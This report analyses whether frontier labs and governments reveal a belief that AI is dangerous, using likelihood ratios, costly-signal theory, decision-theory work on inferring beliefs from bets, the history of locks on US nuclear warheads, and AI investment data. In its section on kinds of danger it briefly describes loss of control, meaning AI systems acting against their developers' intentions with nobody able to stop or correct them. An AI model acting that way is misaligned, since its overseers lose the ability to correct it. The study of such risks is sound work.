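# Do Labs and Governments Think AI Is Powerful, or Also Dangerous? What Their Actions Can Show

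## Belief in AI's power and belief in AI's danger

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Above all, they need computing power, or compute, which comes from very large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. They use these chips to train a model and then to run it for customers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using ever larger amounts of data and compute. Better models are therefore expensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for a single year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Governments want the technology too. They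 restrict the sale of advanced chips to rivals and bring AI into their armed forces. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

Some of the people building AI also say it could kill everyone. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems acting as their developers intend, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked why anyone would race toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us.

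One popular answer is that the labs cannot really believe AI is dangerous. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the labs to slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if the companies believe their own warnings, the only moral course is to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they do not, they are frightening millions of people for money.

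The software engineer Sean Goedecke draws the opposite lesson from the same behavior. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, he writes that many researchers expect the first superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to prevent anyone from building a second. Someone who believes that, and who thinks they could build a safe one, should be working around the clock, so fear would lead to frantic building. The media scholar Michael Serazio sees no conflict between building AI and warning that it could cause extinction. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that talk of extinction helps to justify the investment, because nothing could be more powerful than a technology that can end civilization.

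If people cite the same spending both as proof that the labs are afraid and as proof that they are not, it probably proves neither.

### Two beliefs and four combinations

Words like "powerful" and "serious" can cover two different beliefs about AI. Belief in power means believing that AI will greatly change economic output, science or military strength. Belief in danger means believing that AI has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, including for those who build it. Either is a revealed belief when an observer infers it from what an actor does rather than from what the actor says.

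It is easy to move from believing that AI is powerful to believing that it is dangerous. Goedecke does this when he calls a technology important enough for a government to take over completely "a terrifyingly dangerous technology". Governments have taken over railways and coal mines because they were important, and nobody concluded from this that railways threatened human survival. Serazio describes customers reasoning in the opposite direction, assuming that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can also answer emails.

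Since the beliefs are distinct, there are four ways to combine them.

| | Low belief in danger | High belief in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **High belief in power** | Donald Trump, as of September 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic |
| **Low belief in power** | A researcher who thinks AGI is too far off to worry about | Cal Newport |

Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that robots will not take over the world. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, likewise dismisses the risks as overblown, Garekar reports. Amodei believes AI is both powerful and dangerous. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and warned of a real danger of damage to civilization as a whole.

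On the bottom row, Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can create superintelligence. Newport still expects serious harm from the attempt, because the labs give hacking tools to unpredictable programs and let them run for days without supervision. Many people fall into the remaining cell, doubting both AI's power and its danger. When Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao offers an economic argument for doubting AI's power. In an article summarized in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he argues that heavy corporate spending on AI has not produced broad efficiency gains outside the information technology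 sector.

These placements are rough. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump also said winning would help to address the risks, so he concedes that there are some. By November he was saying that he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed on "joint guardrails". Newport thinks current AI can lead to very useful products, so his belief in its power is low only by the labs' standards. Whether he belongs on the right-hand side depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

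### Why the high-power row is the hard one

Someone who expects little from AI has no good reason to put hundreds of billions of dollars into it, so heavy spending is evidence against both low-power cells in the bottom row. The two cells in the top row are harder to tell apart, because people in both have reason to build AI. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest award for his part in inventing modern AI methods, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried. Amodei also runs an AI company and is very worried, so running one does not show which of these views a person holds.

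The most common reason people build AI despite fearing it is that somebody else would build it anyway. Elon Musk has given this as his own reason, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper describes worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each would be safer if all stopped, but none can bring that about by stopping alone. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a single engineer who may think that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but that resigning would barely change the odds. The job also pays six or seven figures. A witness whose testimony to Canada's parliament appears on openparliament.ca similarly described the chief executives as a few years away from building something that scares them, and said they want someone to defuse the race but mostly doubt that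 anyone can.

Newport's dilemma falls short as a test of belief because it concerns what a decent person would do. We can infer from the labs' continued building that they do not believe their warnings only if we also assume that the people in charge act as Newport thinks they should and that they expect stopping to reduce the danger. Many of them do not think stopping would reduce it.

Governments can reason the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1, and *C* can be larger than 1. Roughly, *W* represents a state's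 belief in AI's power, while *C* and the 15% risk together represent its belief in AI's danger.

Suppose a state sets *C* at 2, so that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. A 15% risk then carries an expected loss of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 times the value of a safe win. That is a large loss, but the state may still accept it if pausing would hand a winner-takes-all victory to its rival. Pausing alone also gives limited protection, because the rival may still build an uncontrolled system, which would threaten everyone. In part of the model's range, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome even when both states accept that it will likely end in ruin. The model assumes two rational players and a fixed risk, so it is no guide to how any actual government thinks, but it does show that racing is consistent with a substantial belief in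 danger. To distinguish the two kinds of actor in the top row, an observer needs an action that one would be much more likely to take than the other.

### Four kinds of danger

People who say that AI is dangerous may mean different things. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons. An accident happens when an AI system makes a mistake in a high-stakes situation, without anyone intending harm or the system resisting control. Rendall and colleagues describe how this might happen in a nuclear crisis, if officials under time pressure rely on the judgment of an AI that has missed something any human would grasp. People may also fear a rival's lead, believing that AI is harmful in an opponent's hands.

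That last fear requires only a belief that AI is powerful. A government may be certain that AI always obeys its owner, never malfunctions and never falls into the hands of terrorists. If it also believes that AI will decide wars, it has strong reason to fear a rival's AI, and the more obedient that AI is, the more reason it has. Some analysts worry that an advanced system, doing exactly what its owner wants, could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

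A simple check is to ask whether the worry would go away if the actor were the only one with the technology. Fear of a rival's lead would go away, but fear of accidents or of losing control would remain. Fear of misuse would only partly go away, since a government with a monopoly on AI would still have to worry about theft of the technology and misuse by its own citizens.

So a government can treat AI as dangerous without fearing the technology itself. It may guard AI as closely as its weapons designs, and for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues draw a related distinction. They class war and being overtaken by a rival as dangers familiar from past arms races, and loss of control as the new one.

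Real cases are rarely this clear. Garekar reports that in June 2026 the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Such a drastic step is good evidence that the White House feared misuse, but hardly evidence that it feared losing control of AI. A person can also have more than one of these fears. Amodei warns of catastrophe and also hopes that the United States will beat China to AGI and lead the world, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*.

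### Whose belief is it?

People within a company or government disagree, though this report has so far treated each organization as having a single view. The early history of OpenAI shows how much these disagreements matter. In 2017 Amodei worked there on a safety team of two. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to executives that OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race by forming a coalition of labs. As Hedley recalled it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Alexander, who retells the episode from *The New Yorker*, describes a long struggle between a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Brockman, in which the business faction usually won. If that account is right, OpenAI's conduct in those years is better evidence of who won the arguments than of what its staff believed on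 average.

Worry about AI also varies with rank and occupation. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes the Anthropic employee Samuel Marks as saying that senior employees of AI developers are generally more worried than junior ones. Field asked experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry engineers 3.57. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But a lab employs both safety researchers and engineers, and it also answers to investors, who may want a return on their money and have no opinion about extinction.

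Governments' views are mixed too. The president whose administration banned Anthropic's models in June called the industry's warnings a hoax in September. In China, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, but jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that some may read this as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Chinese AI companies also seem to jacquesthibs to take AGI seriously but superintelligence much less so.

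Even careful writers are quick to infer what states believe from what individuals believe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments signing such an agreement would rate the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. It bases this partly on a public statement by leading figures in AI from the United States and China, who do not set policy in either country. It also argues that any state willing to negotiate would probably share their conviction, which is more plausible but leaves open whether any state is willing.

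An action can also be a compromise that matches nobody's belief. Suppose half of a lab's leaders want to halt and half want to go at full speed, and they settle on full speed with a larger safety team. An outsider might conclude that the lab is moderately concerned, though none of its leaders is. It seems safest to attribute a revealed belief to whoever had the authority to decide on the action, and to treat "OpenAI believes" or "China believes" as shorthand for that.

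### Reading a rival

These distinctions matter most when one government has to judge another. In the part of their model that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to do so. If one state takes its rival's spending as proof that the rival doesn't fear AI, it will keep racing because it expects any offer to fail, and both will lose an agreement they wanted. A government can also make the opposite mistake and take its rival's spending as a sign that the rival fears the technology, when the rival fears only falling behind. It may then count on a partner that will break the agreement as soon as doing so looks advantageous. Such misreadings may already be happening. Prominent American think tanks call for an AGI Manhattan Project to avoid losing to China, while China does not appear to be racing toward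 AGI, according to The Wire China. ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that when American lab leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry described the American debate as "fear-mongering", and the proposal came across in China as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

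## When an action can tell the two beliefs apart

P is an actor who believes that AI is powerful and safe, and PD is one who believes that it is powerful and dangerous. If both are equally likely to take an action, the action doesn't help an observer tell which belief the actor holds, however dramatic it looks. The more their chances of taking it differ, the more the observer learns.

The likelihood ratio measures the difference by dividing the probability of the action if the actor is PD by its probability if the actor is P. The observer multiplies the odds that the actor is PD by this ratio, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence. The table starts from even odds. Its probabilities for P and PD are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real lab or government.

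| What the observer sees | Probability if P | Probability if PD | Likelihood ratio | Chance of PD afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy investment | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 47% |
| A costly unilateral delay | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 86% |
| No such delay | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 42% |

In a costly unilateral delay, an actor accepts a loss by holding back a system it could have released, while its rivals carry on. After seeing a delay, the observer puts the probability that the actor is PD at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. Most PD actors in this example never delay, but a delay is still strong evidence of fear because P actors almost never do it. Heavy investment barely changes the estimate, since both kinds of actor usually invest.

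The bottom row matters most for the popular argument that the labs cannot be afraid because they have not stopped. Failing to delay lowers the chance of PD only from 50% to 42%, because 70% of fearful actors don't delay either. Newport's dilemma assumes that far more of them would stop. If 95% would, carrying on would cut the chance of PD to 5%, and the labs' behavior would nearly settle whether they are afraid. So the disagreement with Newport is largely about how often fearful actors stop.

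Five missed chances to delay would bring the estimate down to 18% if each were independent of the others, but they probably aren't. A lab that carries on because it expects its rivals to do so has the same reason every time, so an observer who has seen the first missed chance learns little more from the fifth.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts by giving PD a 10% chance should move to 40% after seeing a costly delay, which is a large change but still leaves P more likely. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly an action favors PD and still disagree about which belief the actor holds.

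### Why building is compatible with fear

Suppose an actor is deciding whether to build an advanced AI system. It thinks that building carries a probability *p* of catastrophe. If all goes well it gains *G*, and if not it loses *L*, with both measured against not building. An actor that goes by expected value builds if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, which is the same as *p*/(1 − *p*) < *G*/*L*.

An observer who sees the actor building learns nothing about *p* except that this inequality holds. If the actor thinks the loss would be nine times as large as the gain, *G*/*L* is 1/9, and building is consistent with any *p* below 10%. If the actor thinks the loss would be only three times as large, building is consistent with any *p* below 25%. Both ranges include zero, so an actor with no fear could make the same decision.

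These thresholds are close to figures that people in the industry give. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". For someone at the bottom of that range, building makes sense if the gain is worth more than a ninth of the loss, and for someone at the top, if it is worth more than a third. Those valuations may seem reckless, but holding them is not inconsistent.

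An actor that believes AI is powerful has a larger *G*, because it expects AI to do more for medicine, profits or military strength, and so it will accept more danger. A lab could become more afraid of AI each year and still invest more, as long as the benefits it expected grew faster than the danger it saw. Rising investment is therefore poor evidence that a lab has become less afraid. An actor that thinks others will build AI anyway also counts only the risk it adds itself, so the *p* in its calculation may be far smaller than the chance of catastrophe it gives in interviews.

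Economists have found that the answer can depend on what may look like a technical detail of *G*. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in return for much faster growth. With a ceiling on how good life can get, however rich people become, the planner will pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk can't be eliminated. Without the ceiling, the expected gain from enormous wealth can outweigh the loss from extinction, so two planners who agree exactly on the danger could make opposite decisions.

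Real labs and governments are not benevolent planners. A company may collect a large share of the gain while outsiders would bear most of the loss. That raises *G*/*L* for the company, so its decision to build is compatible with an even higher *p*.

### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists have struggled with a general version of this problem for decades. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, proposed inferring people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Someone who would rather bet $100 on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain is more likely, but this inference holds only if $100 is worth the same to that person in either weather.

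The outcome people bet on often changes how much they value money. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover. She would value extra money more if he recovered. So she may prefer a bet that pays if he recovers, even if she thinks recovery is unlikely, and an observer who infers her beliefs from her bets will overestimate how hopeful she is.

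Choices depend on probabilities multiplied by values, so a change in one can exactly cancel a change in the other. Suppose one builder puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the gain if it is avoided at 1, and the loss if it happens at 9. The expected gain is 0.9 × 1 and the expected loss is 0.1 × 9, so both equal 0.9. A second builder puts the chance at 50% and both the gain and the loss at 1.8, so the expected gain and loss are each 0.5 × 1.8, also 0.9. If the second builder always values gains 1.8 times as much as the first does, and losses one fifth as much, the two will make the same choice every time. Even a complete record of their choices could not show which of them thinks catastrophe is five times as likely.

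Savage gets a unique set of probabilities by assuming that a payoff is worth the same whichever outcome occurs. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this assumption a tacit convention that the axioms of Savage's theory do not imply, and concludes that the resulting probabilities need not be the person's beliefs. Savage conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

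Bets are an especially poor guide to beliefs about catastrophes. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous for her country that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who watches her bets would conclude that she thinks he cannot win. A person who expects human extinction is in much the same position, since nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

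Several people have tried to solve this problem, including the economist Jacques Drèze, who from the 1960s onward studied people who can influence which outcome occurs. Their actions seem more likely to reveal fear of AI, because someone who pays to make a disaster less likely presumably thinks it could happen. But the size of the payment also depends on how bad they think the disaster would be and how much they expect the payment to help, so the amount alone doesn't show how likely they think the disaster is.

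Tsakas instead uses a second uncertain event in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the paralyzed man is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of receiving the real drug. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares whether he got the drug or a placebo, so her bets on that question reflect what she believes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her bets show she would think it 60% likely that he got the drug if he recovered, and 45% likely if he did not. Her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50%, so if *x* is her probability that he recovers, 0.60*x* + 0.45(1 − *x*) = 0.50, and *x* is one third.

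This works because money still has some value to her even if her husband stays paralyzed. It would not work for extinction, and nobody can run such an exercise with a government. Baccelli argues that no complete solution can rely on choices alone. In practice, an observer has to make assumptions about what the actor values or give some weight to what it says.

### Signals that cost something

Actors can easily say things they do not mean. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) sets out the standard reasoning that an action requiring no sacrifice carries no credible information, because an actor with good intentions and one with bad intentions could equally well take it. A costly signal is a statement or action that requires a large sacrifice from an actor who does not mean it, but not necessarily from one who does. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains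 that the sacrifice required of a dishonest sender makes the signal credible. In terms of the likelihood test, that sacrifice makes the wrong kind of actor less likely to take the action.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies them by when the actor incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the actor does afterwards.

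| | Price fixed, whatever the actor does later | Price depends on what the actor does later |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **The actor pays later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Sunk costs are visible but easy to misread. A new data center is a sunk cost, but it shows only that its owner is rich and determined to build. Large investments in facilities for testing AI, one of CSET's examples, are better evidence of fear, though P has some reason to pay for them too, because testing also finds ordinary faults that would put off customers. Any given sum is also weaker evidence when the actor is richer.

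Installment costs continue into the future, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. For AI, CSET suggests lasting arrangements to verify what systems do and to account for the chips in data centers. An actor has to keep these arrangements going to get credit for them. But a government that feared only a rival's lead might also count chips, to make sure that none reach the rival.

An actor ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be painful to break. Most of the theory concerns intentions, such as whether a state really means to fight. Some commitments reveal little about an actor's beliefs about a technology. P will readily promise to stop if its systems prove dangerous, because P does not expect ever to have to keep that promise. A promise to stop when systems reach a certain level of ability is much more informative. P expects to reach that level and would lose a great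 deal by stopping there, so it has good reason to refuse. Tied hands are evidence of fear mainly when an unafraid actor would also expect the trigger to occur, and when somebody can punish a broken promise.

Reducible costs are paid up front, but later benefits may partly offset them. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters save civilian lives if war comes, but a government that was sure of peace would consider them a waste. By the same reasoning, spending that is useful only if AI goes wrong is the most direct evidence that an actor thinks it might. CSET's example is investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect. This is less clear evidence than a shelter, because engineers can also use what they learn to improve a product that already works well.

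Quek also tested the four mechanisms in experiments. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when the cost was low. The experiments measured what persuades people, and a persuasive signal can still be misleading.

Belief in AI's power makes money a weaker signal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that neither sunk costs nor installment costs would work, because an aggressive United States would have even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, and so would gladly pay to look peaceful. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. But they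 warn that if AI brings massive growth, sums that look very large today might later seem trivial.

Their subject is reassurance about intentions, and a state could want to reassure its rivals without fearing the technology. But the point about money still applies here. An actor who expects AI to make it very rich can afford to spend a lot on appearances. Giving up capability or time should hurt it more, because it expects the riches to come from being ahead.

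For the same reason, many sincere actors will send no signal. Yoder finds that the best-known ways for states to reassure each other usually leave even an honest sender worse off in some way. A peaceful country that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to third parties, and one that signs an arms control treaty on generous terms becomes more vulnerable to the other signatory. Signals of toughness often do less harm to a sincere sender, because a leader who intends to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to. In AI, Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* notes that revealing the information needed to prove a project harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property, and that decisive proof may require giving up more flexibility than the developer will accept. So it seems reasonable to give PD only a modest chance of delaying,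 though the exact 30% is made up.

Honest and dishonest actors may also behave alike for long periods. Yoder describes how American observers struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s, when it was cooperating with American-led institutions. China would have cooperated whether it was content with the existing order or wanted to grow stronger before challenging it. Observers face the same problem with a lab that behaves cautiously while regulators are watching.

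Observers often don't read signals the way the theory recommends. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders tended to rely on their own expectations and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored actions that required real sacrifice. Intelligence services concentrated on counting weapons. Leaders who already distrusted an adversary tended to dismiss even major concessions as deception or the product of domestic politics.

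People who watch AI companies can easily do the same. Someone convinced that the labs' fears are marketing can call any delay marketing too. In effect, they raise the probability of a delay under P after the delay has happened. The best protection is probably to write down the probability of a delay under each belief beforehand.

### Locks on nuclear warheads

The United States built thousands of nuclear warheads, which showed that it believed in their power. It is hard to tell from this whether American leaders also feared what might happen to the warheads in their own custody. The decision to put locks on the warheads is better evidence that they did.

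By the early 1960s the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some for use by allied forces. At a German airfield, inspectors found a German aircraft ready for takeoff with American nuclear weapons on board, and a single young American sentry guarding it. The proposed remedy was a coded lock, later called a permissive action link, which would keep a weapon from working until someone entered the right number.

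In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a memo listing four things such locks might do: stop a psychotic individual from setting off a weapon, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would give good protection against a psychotic individual and deter unauthorized use by troops, but that protection against seizure needed more work.

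Wiesner also gave Kennedy five options. The narrower ones covered only weapons assigned to allied forces, and locking all of those would cost about $10 million. A government worried only about foreigners could have stopped there. The broadest option added the weapons of American forces in Europe, including those for aircraft on carriers. It would cost about $23 million in total and take eight months longer. In June, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) recorded that Kennedy had chosen the broadest option. This is good evidence that he feared unauthorized use by Americans as well as by allies.

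The locks' price was trivial for a nuclear power, so their effect on readiness mattered more. A locked weapon will not work if the code fails to arrive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Wiesner replied that commanders could give the code to the American custodian in the field whenever circumstances required, restoring the earlier readiness. The locks therefore reduced readiness, but how much depended on who held the codes.

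A government without such fears would still have had some reason to fit the locks. According to the National Security Archive, a research organization that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser halted the dispersal of weapons to European allies until plans for locks were under way. The locks therefore let the United States station more weapons abroad, which a government interested only in military strength would also have wanted. But this doesn't explain why Kennedy locked the weapons of American forces too. The halt itself is also evidence of such fears, since he gave up some military capability while it lasted.

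Besides locks, which guard against people, weapons designers use mechanisms that guard against accidents, such as a crash or a fire that might set off a warhead. A US Department of Defense handbook separates both kinds of protection from reliability, the probability that a weapon works as intended. Safety means preventing a nuclear detonation under all circumstances except when the president orders one. An actor who believed only in the power of its weapons would spend on reliability and see little point in locks or accident protection.

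A missing safeguard is weak evidence that nobody feared the danger. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) describes how British submarine commanders could in theory launch a nuclear strike without a code from the prime minister's office, unlike their counterparts in the United States, Russia and France. Some people in Britain did fear a rogue officer, but they lost the argument. The writer Peter D. Smith recounts that the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, urged "ironclad" control over the weapons in 1966. The Royal Navy blocked the idea, arguing that it would be invidious to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. Submarines also have a practical reason to do without codes, because it is hard to get messages to them.

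A restriction may also exist only on paper. According to a popular story, the secret code for American land-based missiles was 00000000 for years. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that the story confuses the locks inside warheads with separate launch-control systems. If the story is true of the launch-control systems, an outsider who knew only that they existed would have greatly overestimated the military's caution. A lock that everyone can open does not reduce readiness, so even a commander with no fear of unauthorized use would accept it.

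### Three questions to ask of an action

An observer will rarely have good numbers for the likelihood ratio, but can get some idea of its size by asking three questions.

1. Does the action cost the actor capability or money? If it costs neither, P can take it as easily as PD. Lost capability is usually the better evidence, since an actor who believes in AI's power expects to have plenty of money later.

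2. Does it bind the actor as well as its rivals? A government that fears only a rival's lead will want to hold the rival back and keep its own hands free. Locking allied warheads alone would have fitted that pattern, while locking American ones did not.

3. Would an actor without fear of the technology do it anyway? It might do so to make a profit, please a regulator, attract publicity or cover up a technical problem. If one of these motives would have been enough, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however much the action cost.

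## What investment in AI and bond prices show

A common argument starts from the money that companies spend on AI and ends with a claim about what they believe. In full, it runs like this:

1. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI.
2. The sums will pay off only if AI transforms the economy.
3. So the companies believe in AI's power.
4. Nobody would spend so much on something they expected to end in catastrophe.
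5. So the companies don't believe in AI's danger.

The sums are enormous, and the companies probably do believe in AI's power, although the spending could pay off even if AI changed the world much less. But people who fear extinction can still have good reason to buy AI shares, so the argument's assumption that fear would deter investment is wrong. In the standard theory of interest rates, hope and fear can also have the same effect on rates.

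### How large the commitments are

The $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for a single year is about twice what they planned to spend in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, puts the 2025 figure at more than $300 billion. The review compares that figure with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious single project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. The four companies would spend that much about every seven hours at $650 billion a year.

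Anthropic is a much smaller company, but it has made commitments on a similar scale. In November 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Press totals vary, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a figure more than $300 billion lower when Anthropic first filed its plans in October.

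Some of these promises bind Anthropic much more than others. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google $121.3 billion or more, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. By contrast, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes an agreement that either company can end with 90 days' notice. At the full price of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion at any time. Counting the whole $45 billion as proof of confidence would be a mistake, because Anthropic can still decide not to spend most of it.

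Adding Anthropic's commitments to the cloud companies' spending would also be a mistake. Google, Amazon and Microsoft build data centers partly because customers such as Anthropic have promised to pay for them. If Anthropic has overestimated demand, some of the cloud companies' spending is based on the same mistake.

### Does the spending need a transformed economy?

Economists usually mean something extreme by transformative AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) count AI that stays under human control as transformative if it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Anthropic could cover its costs even if AI produced far less growth than that.

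Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is a rate of $68 billion a year, close to the $70.7 billion in commitments due over the following twelve months. The remaining commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by roughly 70% to match them. It would have to grow further to cover salaries, other costs and the new contracts Anthropic will no doubt sign. But Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion as recently as November 2025, so its managers could expect another 70% growth without expecting anything unusual to happen to the world economy.

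Amodei has described roughly this reasoning. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. To be sure of meeting its obligations, EconoTimes reports, the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he thinks it has about a 90% chance of beating. If he is right about the odds, Anthropic should be able to afford its commitments even if growth disappoints him, though the growth he would find disappointing may still be quite optimistic. Anthropic's customers have promised much less than it has, and they "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

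Lenders had even less need to believe that AI would transform the economy, because they receive the same interest whether it does or merely sells well. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centers and chips. Investors put up much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were lending against growth that had not yet happened. But the chipmaker Broadcom agreed, under certain conditions, to support much of the financing if Anthropic stopped paying, so some of the lenders' trust was in Broadcom.

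Work by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, cited in the Andrews and Farboodi study of bond prices discussed below, supports the other side. The Wachters model what the big technology firms' investment implies about the future. They conclude that the spending, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth for the whole economy, though with great uncertainty. This supports the argument better than any single company's contracts do, but it depends on forecasts from the people whose beliefs are in question.

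### Fear of falling behind

Sarma and colleagues call the investment an implicit forecast, since the companies lose money if they are wrong. They also give two reasons to discount it. The firms that invest the most also tend to make the boldest predictions about AI, so their forecasts and budgets may support each other without any independent evidence. And the money belongs to a few very large companies that have few other investments as attractive.

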